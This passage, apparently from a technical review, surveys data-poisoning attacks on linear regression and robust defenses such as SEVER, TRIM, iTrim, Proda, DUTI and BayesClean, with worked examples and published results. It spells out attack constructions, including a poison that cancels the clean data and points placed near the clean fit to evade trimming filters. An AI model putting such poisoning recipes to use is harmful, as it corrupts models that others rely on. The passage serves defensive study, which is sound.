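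This argument assumes that the clean sample is resilient, meaning that removing any share $\varepsilon$ of it barely changes its averages. For sub-Gaussian features and at least on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ points, such a removal shifts the mean by no more than about $\varepsilon\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$. The counterexample is not resilient, since removing 20 clean points lowers the average of $x^2$ from 0.2 to zero.

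When the features are uncorrelated with variance 1, the excess MSE equals the squared error of the weights, which here is of order $\sigma^2\varepsilon^2\log^2(1/\varepsilon)$. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is 0.2 percent of the noise variance, times an unknown constant. But the required sample is large. For the house-price data, with 275 features and $\varepsilon = 0.20$, $d/\varepsilon^2$ is 6,875 points before any constant factor, while the training set has 467 clean points.

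If the adversary can also change features, a few high-leverage points can break resilience. The extended algorithm first runs a filter that restores resilience, so the rate stays the same. To run the filter, the defender has to know the covariance of the clean features, because the filter looks for directions in which the sample varies more than clean features would.

### SEVER: filtering by gradients

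Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, protect against corrupted features without requiring that knowledge. Their method, SEVER, looks at how each point pulls on the model instead of how badly the model fits it. In linear regression, the gradient of a point's loss is $(w^\top x_i - y_i)\,x_i$, its residual times its features with the sign reversed. The same product determined how far an added point moves a least-squares fit. SEVER works as follows:

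1. Fit the model to the current data in the usual way.
2. Compute every point's gradient at the fitted weights and subtract the average gradient.
3. Find the direction in which these gradients vary most, which is the top singular vector of the gradient matrix.
4. Score each point by the square of its gradient's component in that direction.
5. If the scores add up to less than a threshold, stop. Otherwise draw a random cutoff between zero and the highest score, remove all points at or above it, and go back to step 1.

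The gradients at a least-squares fit add up to zero. If a small group of poisoning points pulls the weights strongly in one direction, the clean points must pull the opposite way, which spreads the gradients out along that direction. In the proof, the filter makes progress by removing corrupted points when this spread is large. If the spread is small, the average gradient must be close to what clean data would give, so the current model is already nearly optimal.

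For linear regression, the adversary may inspect the sample and replace a share $\varepsilon$ of the points, both features and responses. This adversary is at least as powerful as one who can only add points. The guarantee assumes independent noise with variance at most $\xi$, features that vary by at least $\gamma$ in every direction, and bounded fourth moments. With probability at least 0.9, the error of the weights is of order $(\sqrt{\xi\varepsilon}+\varepsilon)/\gamma$, or $\sqrt\varepsilon$ for noise with variance 1.

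Diakonikolas and colleagues give no number for the largest share of poisoned points that SEVER tolerates. They require $\gamma$ to exceed a multiple of $\sqrt{C\varepsilon}$ when the features have variance at most 1, where $C$ bounds the fourth moment. This again excludes data in which a small group of points determines the fit in some direction. If only a share $q$ of the points varies along a direction and the variance there is 1, the fourth moment is about $1/q$, so $q$ has to exceed a multiple of $\varepsilon$. The regression guarantee also needs on the order of $d^5/\varepsilon^2$ points. For 275 features and $\varepsilon = 0.20$ this is about $4 \times 10^{13}$, far more than any real dataset of this kind has, so the case for using SEVER in practice rests on experiments.

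### An attack that hides from loss filters

Those experiments include an attack on ridge regression that needs no search. The attacker gives all $p$ poisoning points the same features and response,

$$x_{\text{bad}} = \frac{1}{a\,p}\,X^\top y, \qquad y_{\text{bad}} = -b ,$$

with a little random variation in the features. If $a = b$, the poisoning points contribute exactly $-X^\top y$ to the least-squares equations. This cancels the contribution of the clean data, and the model predicts zero for everyone.

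In one test, the clean data were 5,000 points with 500 independent Gaussian features. Suppose the true weights have length 1, the attacker adds 500 points ($\alpha = 0.10$), and $a = b = 1$. The poisoning points then have feature vectors of length about 10, compared with about 22 for clean points, and their responses are −1, a typical value. When the model predicts zero, their residuals look ordinary, and a filter that removes large losses discards mostly clean points. But the gradients of the poisoning points all have a component of about 10 in the direction of the true weights, which is the kind of direction SEVER searches for, while those of the clean points average −1.

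Diakonikolas and colleagues compared SEVER with RANSAC and with filters based on loss, feature length and gradient length. On a drug-discovery dataset with 410 features and 10 percent poison, SEVER had a test MSE of 1.42, and the alternatives had 1.51 to 2.33. The test MSE without poison was 1.23. Most of the alternatives did worse than no defense. SEVER's error stayed fairly small when the researchers tuned the attack against it.

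The loss filter in this comparison never restores a point it has removed, so the result does not carry over directly to TRIM. On the synthetic data, the true weights have a much lower trimmed loss than a model that predicts zero, because the noise is small. Solving the trimmed problem exactly would therefore defeat the attack. TRIM might not find that solution, because if its model predicted values near zero, it would also keep the poisoned points and discard the clean points with the largest responses.

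| Guarantee | What the adversary may corrupt | Clean features | Tolerated share $\varepsilon$ | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed optimum (Jagielski and colleagues) | added points, without limits | any | below 1/2 | MSE on $(1-\alpha)n$ clean points only |
| Hard thresholding (Bhatia and colleagues) | responses | Gaussian | below 1/65 | weights: zero without noise, otherwise order $\sigma$ |
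| Trimmed likelihood (Awasthi and colleagues) | responses, and features if their covariance is known | sub-Gaussian | small constant | weights: order $\sigma\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)$ |
| SEVER (Diakonikolas and colleagues) | features and responses | bounded fourth moments | depends on the features | weights: order $\sqrt\varepsilon$ for noise variance 1 |

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work weakens the assumptions on the features and studies how much data and computation the best rates require. *Robustness Quantification of Tail-trimming Effects for Interval CVaR Based Nonlinear Regression* (2026) cites a 2025 bound by Pensia and colleagues for least trimmed squares applied after a filter on the features. The bound replaces the sub-Gaussian assumption with a condition on fourth moments, similar to SEVER's. *RobustLDS* (2026) describes a 2025 analysis under the same moment condition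 that also covers Huber regression and least absolute deviations. That analysis assumes uncorrelated features with variance 1, so a defender needs to know the covariance to rescale real data.

*Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* (2026) derives optimal error rates and proves computational barriers for adversaries who change only responses after seeing the data. *On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples* (2026) reports that when the adversary can replace whole points, exponential-time methods can achieve an error of order $\sigma\varepsilon$. Polynomial-time methods reach $\sigma\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)$ with about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ points, or about 1.9 million for 275 features and $\varepsilon = 0.20$. The paper itself contributes a faster algorithm for Gaussian features with unknown covariance. One-hot columns for neighborhoods and house types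 are far from Gaussian, so that algorithm's guarantee would not cover the house-price data, no matter how many houses a defender collected.

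## Deciding how many points to discard

TRIM keeps exactly $n$ points, so the defender must specify in advance how many of the $N$ training points came from the attacker. Müller and colleagues object that only the attacker knows this number, and that it may well be zero. They therefore want a defense to tolerate a wrong guess and leave unpoisoned data intact.

A defender can sometimes bound the number of poisoned points. Wen and colleagues point out that when an outside party sends a batch of new data, this number can't exceed the size of the batch. With the warfarin data, a defender who fears one malicious contributor could use the size of the largest contribution as the bound. Data from thousands of sensors or anonymous users offer no such limit, and for these Wen and colleagues suggest assuming a poisoning rate of 20 percent. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues test rates of up to 45 percent,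 so they set the defenses that must be told how many points to discard to reject 40 percent throughout. At a true rate of 10 percent, such a defense discards at least a third of the clean points.

### What a wrong guess costs

A guess that is too low leaves poison in the training set. In the earlier example with 100 clean points on the line $y = 0.5x$ and ten poisoning points at $(1,1)$, discarding only five points removes half the poison and lowers the excess MSE from 0.0044 to 0.0014, about a third of its original value.

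A defender who guesses too high also discards clean points, specifically those that fit worst. Suppose a dataset of 100 houses contains no poison. It has 96 ordinary houses, half with a price of 0.4 and half with a price of 0.6, and four waterfront houses with a price of 0.9. The model has an intercept and one 0/1 feature for the waterfront, with a ridge penalty of $\kappa = 3.84$. Because the waterfront group is small, the penalty halves its weight from 0.4 to 0.2. The four waterfront houses then have residuals of 0.19, while no ordinary house has a residual above 0.11. If the defender discards four points, they will be the four waterfront houses, and the refitted model's waterfront weight will be zero. The MSE on the training points falls from 0.0111 to 0.0100, but the MSE on all 100 houses rises to 0.0160.

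*When Does Trimming Help Conformal Prediction?* (2026), which studies trimming in a different statistical procedure, calls these two problems retained contamination and clean trimming distortion.

Müller and colleagues measured both on the warfarin, loan and house-price data. They added 4 percent poison with Flip, their attack that attaches extreme responses to real features, and ran TRIM with guesses of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 percent. For each guess, they trained regressors on the points that TRIM kept and computed the MSE on separate test data. The average error over the three datasets was lowest at the correct guess of 4 percent and higher for guesses above or below it, so overestimating to be safe also increases error.

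Some robust methods are less sensitive to the assumed corruption rate. *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (2025) fixed the true rate at 20 percent and varied the assumed rate from 1 to 46 percent. Most of the estimators performed almost the same at every assumed rate, and only one got worse when the assumed rate was too low. Unlike TRIM, one of the stable methods tests the remaining data to determine when to stop, and it uses the assumed rate only to set how many points to remove per round.

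### Why cross-validation picks the wrong number

The usual way to set an unknown quantity in a learning algorithm is cross-validation, which tries several values and keeps the one that best predicts held-out data. Müller and colleagues reject it because the held-out data would also contain poison, which is the same reason it was ruled out for relearning the ridge penalty.

The example with ten points at $(1,1)$ shows how badly this can fail. Suppose the held-out data have the same proportions of clean and poisoned points as the training data.

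| Points discarded | Slope | Error on held-out mixture | Excess MSE on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.615 | 0.0175 | 0.0044 |
| 5 | 0.565 | 0.0185 | 0.0014 |
| 10 | 0.500 | 0.0227 | 0 |

Cross-validation ranks the three models in the reverse of their true order. The undefended fit minimizes squared error on the mix of clean and poisoned data, so any defense that moves the model away from that fit looks harmful.

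The defender could score the models by their median held-out error, which a minority of poisoning points cannot push arbitrarily high. But large errors on a small group of clean points also have little effect on the median. In the waterfront example, the model that discarded the waterfront houses would get the better score.

### iTrim: looking for a bend in the training loss

iTrim, the defense that Müller and colleagues propose, uses the training loss instead of held-out data. The idea is that discarding poison lowers the loss steeply, while discarding clean points lowers it only a little. The algorithm works as follows:

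1. Choose a maximum poisoning level and divide the range from zero to that maximum into equal steps.
2. Run TRIM once for each value on this grid, and record the training loss on the points it keeps.
3. Go through the values in increasing order and stop at the first one whose loss differs from the previous loss by less than a threshold $t$.
4. Run TRIM with that value and return the points it keeps.

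Müller and colleagues set $t = 0.001$ for data scaled to $[0,1]$. In the one-feature example with ten poisoning points at $(1,1)$, a grid with steps of two points gives the following curve:

| Points discarded | Training loss | Drop from previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0175 | – |
| 2 | 0.0149 | 0.0026 |
| 4 | 0.0120 | 0.0029 |
| 6 | 0.0086 | 0.0034 |
| 8 | 0.0046 | 0.0040 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.0046 |
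| 12 | 0 | 0 |

The curve bends at ten, the true number of poisoning points, but the published rule selects twelve because it takes one more step to confirm that the loss has stopped falling. For the same reason, the earliest it can stop on an unpoisoned dataset is the first nonzero value on the grid, so it always discards some clean points.

In the main experiment, Müller and colleagues used the same 26 datasets and seven regressors as in their tests of Flip, with 0 to 10 percent poison, a level the defender did not know. TRIM always used an estimate of 14 percent, while iTrim searched a grid of six values from 0 to 14 percent. iTrim had a lower test error on average, with the clearest advantage below 8 percent poison, where TRIM's estimate was furthest from the true level. One run of iTrim took 1.6 minutes on average.

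They also repeated the warfarin case study, using Flip to generate 2 percent poison. The table gives the mean absolute error for some of the models.

| Model | Clean | Poisoned | Poisoned, with iTrim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge | 8.49 | 10.99 | 8.51 |
| LASSO | 8.49 | 11.20 | 8.49 |
| Neural network | 10.05 | 12.33 | 9.86 |
| Support vector regression | 10.85 | 12.52 | 11.19 |

Across all seven models, the error with iTrim was between 2 percent below and 3 percent above the clean error. The median change in the number of patients with an acceptable dose was zero, compared with a fall of 21 percent without iTrim. These are good results, but Flip makes its false responses as large as it can, so the bend is about as sharp as any attack could produce.

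### When the bend disappears

Removing a share $s$ of the points in one grid step lowers the mean loss by roughly $s\,(r^2 - L)$, where $r^2$ is the average squared residual of the removed points and $L$ is the current loss. The grid runs from 0 to 14 percent in steps of 2.8 percent, so with $t = 0.001$ and a small $L$, iTrim stops once the points it would discard next have residuals below about 0.2. Most regressors in the experiments had a clean MSE of around 0.003, which corresponds to a typical residual of 0.055. The search can therefore stop while the remaining poison has residuals more than three times as large as those of typical clean points.

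The same formula casts doubt on two claims that Müller and colleagues make about the settings. The first is that thresholds from 0.0001 to 0.05 perform comparably. Residuals on this scale are at most about 1, so removing 2.8 percent of the points can hardly lower the loss by more than 0.028, and a threshold of 0.05 would end the search at the first step on almost any dataset. The second is that the number of grid values has little influence. With 60 values instead of six, each step would remove only 0.24 percent of the points, and even removing poison with residuals of 0.6 would lower the loss by less than 0.001 per step. A defender who refines the grid therefore has to lower the threshold in proportion.

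No threshold helps if the poisoning points have ordinary residuals. Suppose the clean responses in the one-feature example lie 0.1 above or below the line, and the attacker puts ten points at $(1, 0.65)$, 0.15 above the line. The undefended training loss is 0.0107, and discarding the two points with the largest residuals lowers it to 0.0105. Both are clean, because the poison has pulled the fitted line toward itself. The loss declines smoothly as more points are discarded, with no visible change at the true number of poisoning points. BayesClean, a defense by Carnerero-Cano and colleagues, doesn't need an assumed poisoning rate because it rejects points according to the model's predictive variance.

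### Comparing the models instead of the losses

Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar (2022), in *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level*, give a selection rule with a proof. It applies to any estimator with a known error bound $f(\beta)$ that holds whenever the assumed corruption level $\beta$ is at least the true level. The bound has to grow with $\beta$. The defender computes an estimate $x_\beta$ for each value on a grid and picks the smallest $\hat\beta$ for which

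$$d(x_\beta, x_{\hat\beta}) \le f(\beta) + f(\hat\beta) \quad\text{for all } \beta \ge \hat\beta ,$$

where $d$ is the distance between two estimates.

Every guess $\beta$ at or above the true level $\beta^*$ gives an estimate within $f(\beta)$ of the truth, so any two of these estimates differ by at most the sum of their bounds. The true level therefore passes the test (assuming it is on the grid), and the rule picks either $\beta^*$ or a smaller level. The chosen estimate is then within $2f(\beta^*)$ of $x_{\beta^*}$, which is itself within $f(\beta^*)$ of the truth. The total error is at most $3f(\beta^*)$, three times the bound for a defender who knew $\beta^*$.

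For trimmed regression, the defender would compare the fitted weights at different guesses. Jain and colleagues leave the extension to regression open, and the error bounds for trimming would be hard to use for this because they contain the noise level and unspecified constants. Not knowing the noise level is a serious obstacle. Jain and colleagues prove that no method for estimating even a simple average can achieve the usual accuracy if both the corruption level and the spread of the clean data are unknown. In their example, nine tenths of the values are zero and one tenth have some positive value. The clean data could be all zeros, some of which an adversary has replaced, or it could include a rare group with the positive value. The sample looks the same in both cases, but the correct averages differ. Similarly, a defender looking at four expensive waterfront houses needs outside knowledge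 about houses to decide whether they are poisoned points or a rare group in the clean data.

Even a defender who gets a good estimate without knowing what share of the data is contaminated may be unable to tell how good it is. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals* (2024) proves that an interval for the mean of a Gaussian has to be exponentially wider when this share is unknown. *Confidence Intervals for Linear Models with Arbitrary Noise Contamination* (2025) finds that intervals for single regression weights must also be significantly wider, even though it assumes the contamination is independent of the features. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (2026) explains that the error bound of a robust estimate depends on the unknown share, so it cannot serve directly as a margin of error.

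### Proda: many small random groups

Proda, the defense of Wen and colleagues, also needs an assumed poisoning rate, but they argue that overestimating the rate mainly makes Proda slower. Proda fits a model to each of many small random groups of points, extends each group to the $n$ points closest to its model, refits the model to those points, and keeps the set with the lowest MSE.

Suppose Proda draws $k$ groups of $\gamma$ points, at least one of which has to be free of poison. At a poisoning rate of $\varepsilon$, a single group is clean with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^\gamma$, so all $k$ groups contain poison with probability $\bigl(1-(1-\varepsilon)^\gamma\bigr)^k$. Wen and colleagues want this to be at most $10^{-5}$, which leads to the number of groups mentioned earlier:

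$$k \;\ge\; \frac{\ln 10^{-5}}{\ln\bigl(1-(1-\varepsilon)^\gamma\bigr)} \;\approx\; \frac{11.5}{(1-\varepsilon)^\gamma} .$$

At $\varepsilon = 0.20$, a group of 10 points is clean with probability 0.107, so Proda needs 102 groups. A group of 50 is clean about once in 70,000 draws, so Proda needs about 807,000 groups. Each extra point per group raises the number of groups needed by about a quarter.

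The formula assumes independent draws, but Proda draws each group's points without replacement, which makes large clean groups rarer. With 300 clean points and 75 poisoning points, the formula's 807,000 groups of 50 leave about a 1 percent chance that none is clean, a thousand times the intended value. The defender would need about 2 million groups to reach the intended value.

The groups also have to grow with the number of features $d$. Wen and colleagues observed that the results become stable only when $\gamma$ approaches $d^2$. Citing computational limits, they tested the defense on only the first 5 of 275 features in the house-price data, 4 of 89 in the loan data, 3 of 204 in the warfarin data and 8 of 15 in the bicycle data. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues kept more features (13 to 88) but used groups of only five points, also to save time. Five points cannot determine a model with 14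 or more coefficients. Neither set of experiments shows how Proda would perform at its recommended group size on data with many features.

Wen and colleagues also tested wrong guesses of the poisoning rate, using LASSO, groups of 70 and their own attack, Nopt. The table gives the MSE when the true rate is 20 percent.

| Dataset | No poison | Assumed rate 10% | Assumed rate 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
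| House prices | 0.030 | 0.075 | 0.005 |
| Loans | 0.038 | 0.069 | 0.028 |
| Warfarin | 0.036 | 0.104 | 0.003 |
| Bicycles | 0.015 | 0.068 | below $10^{-18}$ |

Underestimating the rate leaves poison in. An assumed rate of 20 percent also gave low errors when the true rate was only 4 percent, so Wen and colleagues recommend guessing high. But they describe their error measure as the MSE on the dataset that the defense returns, which would explain how the error on real bicycle rentals could be almost zero. Discarding more points lowers this MSE even if all the discarded points are clean, as with the four waterfront houses. The figures therefore don't contradict the test errors of Müller and colleagues, which rose when TRIM discarded too much.

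Proda may not return a clean set even if one of its groups is clean. Like TRIM with many restarts, it picks the set with the lowest error, so it fails when a poisoned set fits better than the clean data.

### Using a few trusted points

If the defender has a small set of points known to be clean, the simplest way to use them would be to run TRIM with several guesses at how many points to discard and keep the model that predicts the clean points best. DUTI ("debugging using trusted items") uses the clean points to find individual bad points. *Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items* (Zhang, Zhu and Wright, 2018) introduced it for wrong labels in general, including those caused by historical bias as well as sabotage.

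DUTI looks for the smallest changes to the training responses that would make the refitted model agree with the trusted points. Let $\delta_i$ be the change to response $y_i$, and let $(u_j, v_j)$ be the $m$ trusted points, each with a confidence $c_j$. For squared loss, the problem is

$$\min_{\delta}\; \frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m c_j\,(u_j^\top\theta - v_j)^2 + \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N (x_i^\top\theta - y_i - \delta_i)^2 + \frac{\tau}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N|\delta_i| ,$$

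where $\theta$ is the learner's fit to the changed responses. This is a bilevel problem like the attacker's, except that the defender now adjusts the data and anticipates the refit. For ridge regression it is convex, because the refitted weights are a linear function of the responses.

The weight $\tau$ controls how many responses change. DUTI starts at the largest value that changes any response and halves it repeatedly, collecting the changed points until their number exceeds the defender's budget. An expert then checks the flagged points, starting with those flagged first. The defender has to decide how many points an expert can examine, instead of guessing how many are poisoned.

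The second term of the objective is essential for identifying the poisoned points. In the example with ten points at $(1,1)$, restoring the slope of 0.5 requires lowering the responses at $x = 1$ by 5 in total. Lowering the clean responses near $x = 1$ instead would correct the slope with only slightly more total change. The trusted points alone therefore show that the line is too steep but give little information about which points made it so. The second term favors changing the poisoned responses because that brings all the points back onto one line.

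Zhang and colleagues tested regression on a toy problem with 100 points along a noisy sine curve. They flipped one of its peaks, which gave 24 points false responses, and placed three trusted points near one side of that peak. The first 25 points DUTI flagged included errors all along the peak. Two simpler methods, one of which flags the points nearest to a trusted one, missed about half. This test used a flexible kernel model. All the tests on real data were classification tasks, so they provide little evidence about optimized poison in linear regression.

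DUTI assumes that the trusted points are correct and that they lie where the poisoning changes the model's predictions. In the one-feature example, a trusted point at $x = 0$ is useless because every line through the origin predicts 0 there. DUTI also assumes that the learner would fit the trusted points if the training responses were correct. If the true relationship is curved and the model is linear, or if the trusted points come from a region that the training data hardly cover, DUTI will flag clean points. Because DUTI retrains the model repeatedly, the 2018 implementation could handle only a few thousand training points.

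Carnerero-Cano and colleagues later tested DUTI against poisoned linear regression, with trusted sets about 3 percent as large as the training sets. It performed well on three of the four datasets, but not on the Boston housing data, where the defender had eight trusted points for a model with 13 features, too few to reveal errors in every direction.

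## Poisoning points placed close to the clean data

TRIM and iTrim treat the points with the largest residuals as likely poison. This works only if poisoning points fit worse than clean ones, but the defender measures the fit with a model that the poison has already shifted. An attacker can exploit this by adding many points at a moderate distance from the clean data. Each one pulls weakly on the model, but together they can shift it so far that clean points have the larger residuals.

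### How the residuals change places

Suppose the clean data are 100 points, in pairs at $x = 0.01, 0.03, \dots, 0.99$. One point of each pair lies 0.1 above the line $y = 0.5x$ and the other lies 0.1 below it, so the clean fit still has a slope of 0.5. The attacker adds points at $(1, 0.8)$, which is 0.3 above the clean line. The defender runs TRIM with the correct number of points to discard. TRIM starts from a fit to all the data instead of a fit to a random subset, so the result doesn't depend on chance.

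| Poisoning points | Rate ε | Excess MSE, no defense | Excess MSE, TRIM | Clean points discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.0016 | 0 | 0 |
| 19 | 0.16 | 0.0040 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.17 | 0.0042 | 0.0119 | 20 |
| 25 | 0.20 | 0.0055 | 0.0153 | 25 |

With 19 poisoning points, TRIM recovers the clean fit. With 20, it nearly triples the damage.

The case with 25 poisoning points shows how this happens. The undefended slope is 0.629, which leaves the poisoning points with a residual of 0.171. Because 22 clean points below the line have larger residuals, TRIM discards those 22 and only three poisoning points. With fewer points below the line in the fit, the slope rises to 0.700. In the next round, TRIM restores the three poisoning points and discards three more clean points instead. It stops at a slope of 0.714, with all the poisoning points still in the training set.

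Restarts could help with 20 poisoning points, because the clean data have a lower trimmed loss (0.0100) than the wrong solution (0.0117). With 25, the wrong solution has the lower loss (0.0099), so a defender who tried many starts and kept the solution with the lowest loss would choose it. The TRIM theorem still holds, since the MSE on the 75 clean points that TRIM keeps is 0.0108, below the theorem's bound of 0.0133. The large errors are on the 25 clean points that TRIM discards.

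Statisticians call it masking when outliers pull the fit toward themselves and so look normal, and swamping when clean points look anomalous as a result. *Cellwise and Casewise Robust Multivariate Regression with Inference* (2026) illustrates both with 200 cases, 20 of them outliers. A classical fit wrongly flagged many clean cases, while the paper's robust method flagged all 20 outliers and almost nothing else. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) traces warnings about masking back to 1974. How strongly one point masks another depends on their residuals, their leverages and how much the response of one affects the prediction at the other.

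*A Fast Algorithm for Robust Regression with Penalised Trimmed Squares* (2009) describes masking in a method closely related to least trimmed squares, where a group of identical outliers with high leverage can go undeleted. The paper proposes measuring leverage against a subset of the data without unusual features, though this may also delete some good points. This remedy would not help in the example above, because the poisoning points are at $x = 1$, next to clean points at $x = 0.99$, and only their responses are unusual.

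### Earlier attacks that get past filters

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) describes attacks on classifiers designed to get past five filters that remove anomalous points before training. The filters measured distance from the class average (in two ways), training loss, distance from the nearest neighbors and fit to a low-dimensional subspace. The attacks placed many poisoning points at almost the same spot, so that each had close neighbors and fitting them greatly reduced the training loss. Two of the three attacks first chose a bad model for the learner to fit, then looked for points with a low loss under that model. With three poisoning points per 100 clean ones, the error of a spam filter rose from 3 to 24 percent, and that of a classifier of film reviews from 12 to 29 percent, whichever filter the defender used. A classifier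 that told handwritten 1s from 7s was barely affected. The filter based on training loss worked much better when the attacker was wrong about the learner's loss function or training procedure, because the poisoning points then no longer had a low loss under the model the learner fitted.

The attacks on learned indexes described earlier naturally produce inconspicuous points, because the most damaging keys sit next to existing ones. Kornaropoulos, Ren and Tamassia (2020), in *The Price of Tailoring the Index to Your Data*, therefore expected that TRIM could not remove them without also removing many legitimate keys. Sato and colleagues, who found that 4 percent poison raised the MSE up to tenfold, expect Huber regression and RANSAC to have similar trouble. Neither paper tested these defenses. The case is also unusual because each inserted key changes the responses of clean points, so TRIM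 would have to recompute the ranks every time it discarded a key.

### An objective with a price on being noticed

For ordinary regression, the main evidence comes from the 2026 experiments of Carnerero-Cano and colleagues. Their attacker does not know the defense, so the objective combines the damage with a general penalty for looking unusual:

$$\max_{D_p}\; \omega\,\frac{\mathcal{L}(D_{\text{val}}, \theta^*)}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{ref}}} - (1-\omega)\,\frac{\mathcal{R}(D_p)}{\mathcal{R}_{\text{ref}}},$$

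where $\theta^*$ is the learner's fit to the poisoned training set. (The paper writes the weight $\omega$ as α, which has nothing to do with the poisoning ratio.) At $\omega = 1$ the attacker cares only about damage, and lower values put more weight on stealth.

The penalty $\mathcal{R}$ depends on the clean model and its residual standard deviation $\sigma$. It multiplies two losses of the poisoning points, one measured from the clean model raised by $\sigma$ and the other from the clean model lowered by $\sigma$. For a single point with a residual $r$ under the clean model, this comes to

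$$\mathcal{R} = \tfrac14\,(r^2 - \sigma^2)^2 .$$

The penalty is zero when the point lies exactly one standard deviation from the clean model. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues describe the function as penalizing points near the bounds of a confidence interval, but the formula does the opposite and draws points toward those bounds. This suits the attacker because a typical clean point also lies about $\sigma$ from the clean model. A penalty that grew with the distance from the clean model would draw the poisoning points onto it, where they do no harm.

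The attack optimizes points in batches, and a batch's penalty is zero only if all its points lie on the same side of the clean model. A batch with half its points above the model and half below has a higher penalty than one with every point on the model. The penalty therefore also keeps the points in a batch from canceling each other out.

The two reference values put damage and penalty on a similar scale. $\mathcal{R}_{\text{ref}}$ is the largest penalty that any batch incurs in the attack with $\omega = 1$, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ref}}$ is the validation loss just before the current batch. In a synthetic example without this scaling, the penalty dominated, and the poison jumped from far outside the clean data to well inside it as $\omega$ fell from 1 to 0.6. Scaling made the change gradual. But both reference values depend on the dataset, so a weight of 0.3 does not correspond to the same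 distance from the clean model on every dataset.

### What stealth costs the attacker

Each poisoning point does less harm when it is close to the clean model. In the one-feature example, ten points at $(1,1)$ raise the slope by 0.115. The attacker needs 21 points at $(1, 0.8)$ for the same effect, and no number of points at $(1, 0.6)$ would be enough, because they cannot raise the fitted line above themselves.

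A simple estimate shows that an attack designed only for stealth can do little damage. Suppose the poisoning points have ordinary features and lie $\sigma$ above the clean model. At a poisoning rate of $\varepsilon$, they raise every prediction by $\varepsilon\sigma$, for an excess MSE of $\varepsilon^2\sigma^2$. That is 4 percent of the noise variance at $\varepsilon = 0.20$ and 20 percent at $\varepsilon = 0.45$. An attacker who also chose the features could do more. The experimental results are consistent in direction with this estimate: without a defense, test error rose with $\omega$ on all four datasets.

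An attacker who has broken into a common type of sensor can supply the extra points, but an average contributor to the warfarin data cannot.

### How the defenses did

The experiments used four datasets:

| Dataset | Training points | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Loan interest rates | 3,361 | 88 |
| Heart disease | 1,599 | 28 |
| Boston house prices | 253 | 13 |
| Energy use of appliances | 9,868 | 16 |

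Carnerero-Cano and colleagues raised the poisoning rate from zero to 45 percent in steps of about 7.5 percentage points and averaged every result over ten random splits of the data. They tested TRIM, Huber regression, SEVER (which filters points by their gradients), Proda and DUTI. They defined each defense's gain as the reduction in test MSE compared with no defense, so a negative gain means the defense made predictions worse.

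At $\omega = 1$, some defenses helped only at poisoning rates below about 15 percent and raised the error at higher rates. TRIM, SEVER and Proda mostly did well at low poisoning rates and worse at high ones, at all weights. At $\omega = 0.1$, most defenses gave a higher error than no defense at all. Huber regression did poorly at every weight on all the datasets except appliances. The attacks also worked on neural networks with two hidden layers, where most of the defenses did even worse.

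The results at $\omega = 0.1$ are hard to interpret, although they look the worst for defenders. TRIM, SEVER and Proda discarded 40 percent of the training points in every test. When the attack adds only a few percent to the error, losing that many clean points can easily raise the error more than the poison does. The gain is then negative even if the defense removes some of the poison. At a poisoning rate of 45 percent, a defense that discards 40 percent also cannot remove all the poison, however well it ranks the points.

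The failures at $\omega = 1$ and rates between 15 and 40 percent are better evidence that some poisoning points end up with smaller residuals than clean points. At 30 percent poison, for example, a defense that discards 40 percent of the data could remove every poisoning point. If it still does worse than no defense, it has probably kept poisoning points and discarded clean points needed for a good fit.

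Two synthetic examples show this. The clean points follow the line $y = 0.8x$, with $x$ between −5 and 5 and noise with a standard deviation of 1.2. In the first example, the attacker simply keeps the poison within a limited range of values. TRIM discards several clean points and none of the poison, and its line ends up further from the clean line than the undefended line is. In the second, TRIM is given the exact number of points to discard. It removes the poison when the poisoning rate is 20 percent but misses some of it from about 24 percent upward. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues believe that at these higher rates the clean points' average error on the poisoned model approaches or exceeds that of the poison, and they leave a fuller test to future work.

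The 24 percent limit comes from one arrangement of points with one feature and does not hold in general. In the example with 100 clean points, TRIM already fails at 17 percent. The limit depends on how far out the poisoning points lie, how noisy the clean data are and where TRIM starts.

### BayesClean

BayesClean, the defense of Carnerero-Cano and colleagues that does without an assumed poisoning rate, needs no trusted data either. It uses Bayesian linear regression, which gives a probability distribution over the weights instead of a single best set. The prediction for a point with features $x$ is then a Gaussian with a mean $\mu(x)$ and a variance

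$$v(x) = s^2 + x^\top\Sigma\,x ,$$

where $s^2$ is the estimated noise variance and $\Sigma$ describes the remaining uncertainty about the weights. The defense works as follows:

1. Fit the Bayesian model to all the training data, clean and poisoned. The noise variance and the strength of the penalty on the weights are estimated from the same data.
2. Compute the mean and standard deviation of the prediction at every training point.
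3. Accept the points within 0.5 standard deviations of the mean, flag those between 0.5 and 1.5 for inspection, and reject the rest.
4. Train the regression model on the accepted points.

In the experiments nobody inspected the flagged points, and the defense dropped them too. (The printed rule compares $|y|$ with $|\mu + 0.5\sqrt{v}|$. Taken literally, it would reject a point lying exactly on a prediction of −3 when the standard deviation is 1, so the steps above follow the paper's description in words.)

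With clean data and a known noise level, more training points always make the predictive variance smaller. Poison can make it larger, because the model has to estimate $s^2$ from the residuals, and no single line fits both groups of points. Suppose again that the poisoning points have ordinary features and lie at a height $r$ above the clean model. With many more points than features, the predictive variance is about

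$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma^2 + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,r^2 .$$

This exceeds the clean value $\sigma^2$ only if $r$ is greater than $\sigma/\sqrt{1-\varepsilon}$, which is $1.12\sigma$ at a rate of 20 percent. The stealthiest poison in these experiments, at a height of about $\sigma$, would slightly reduce the variance.

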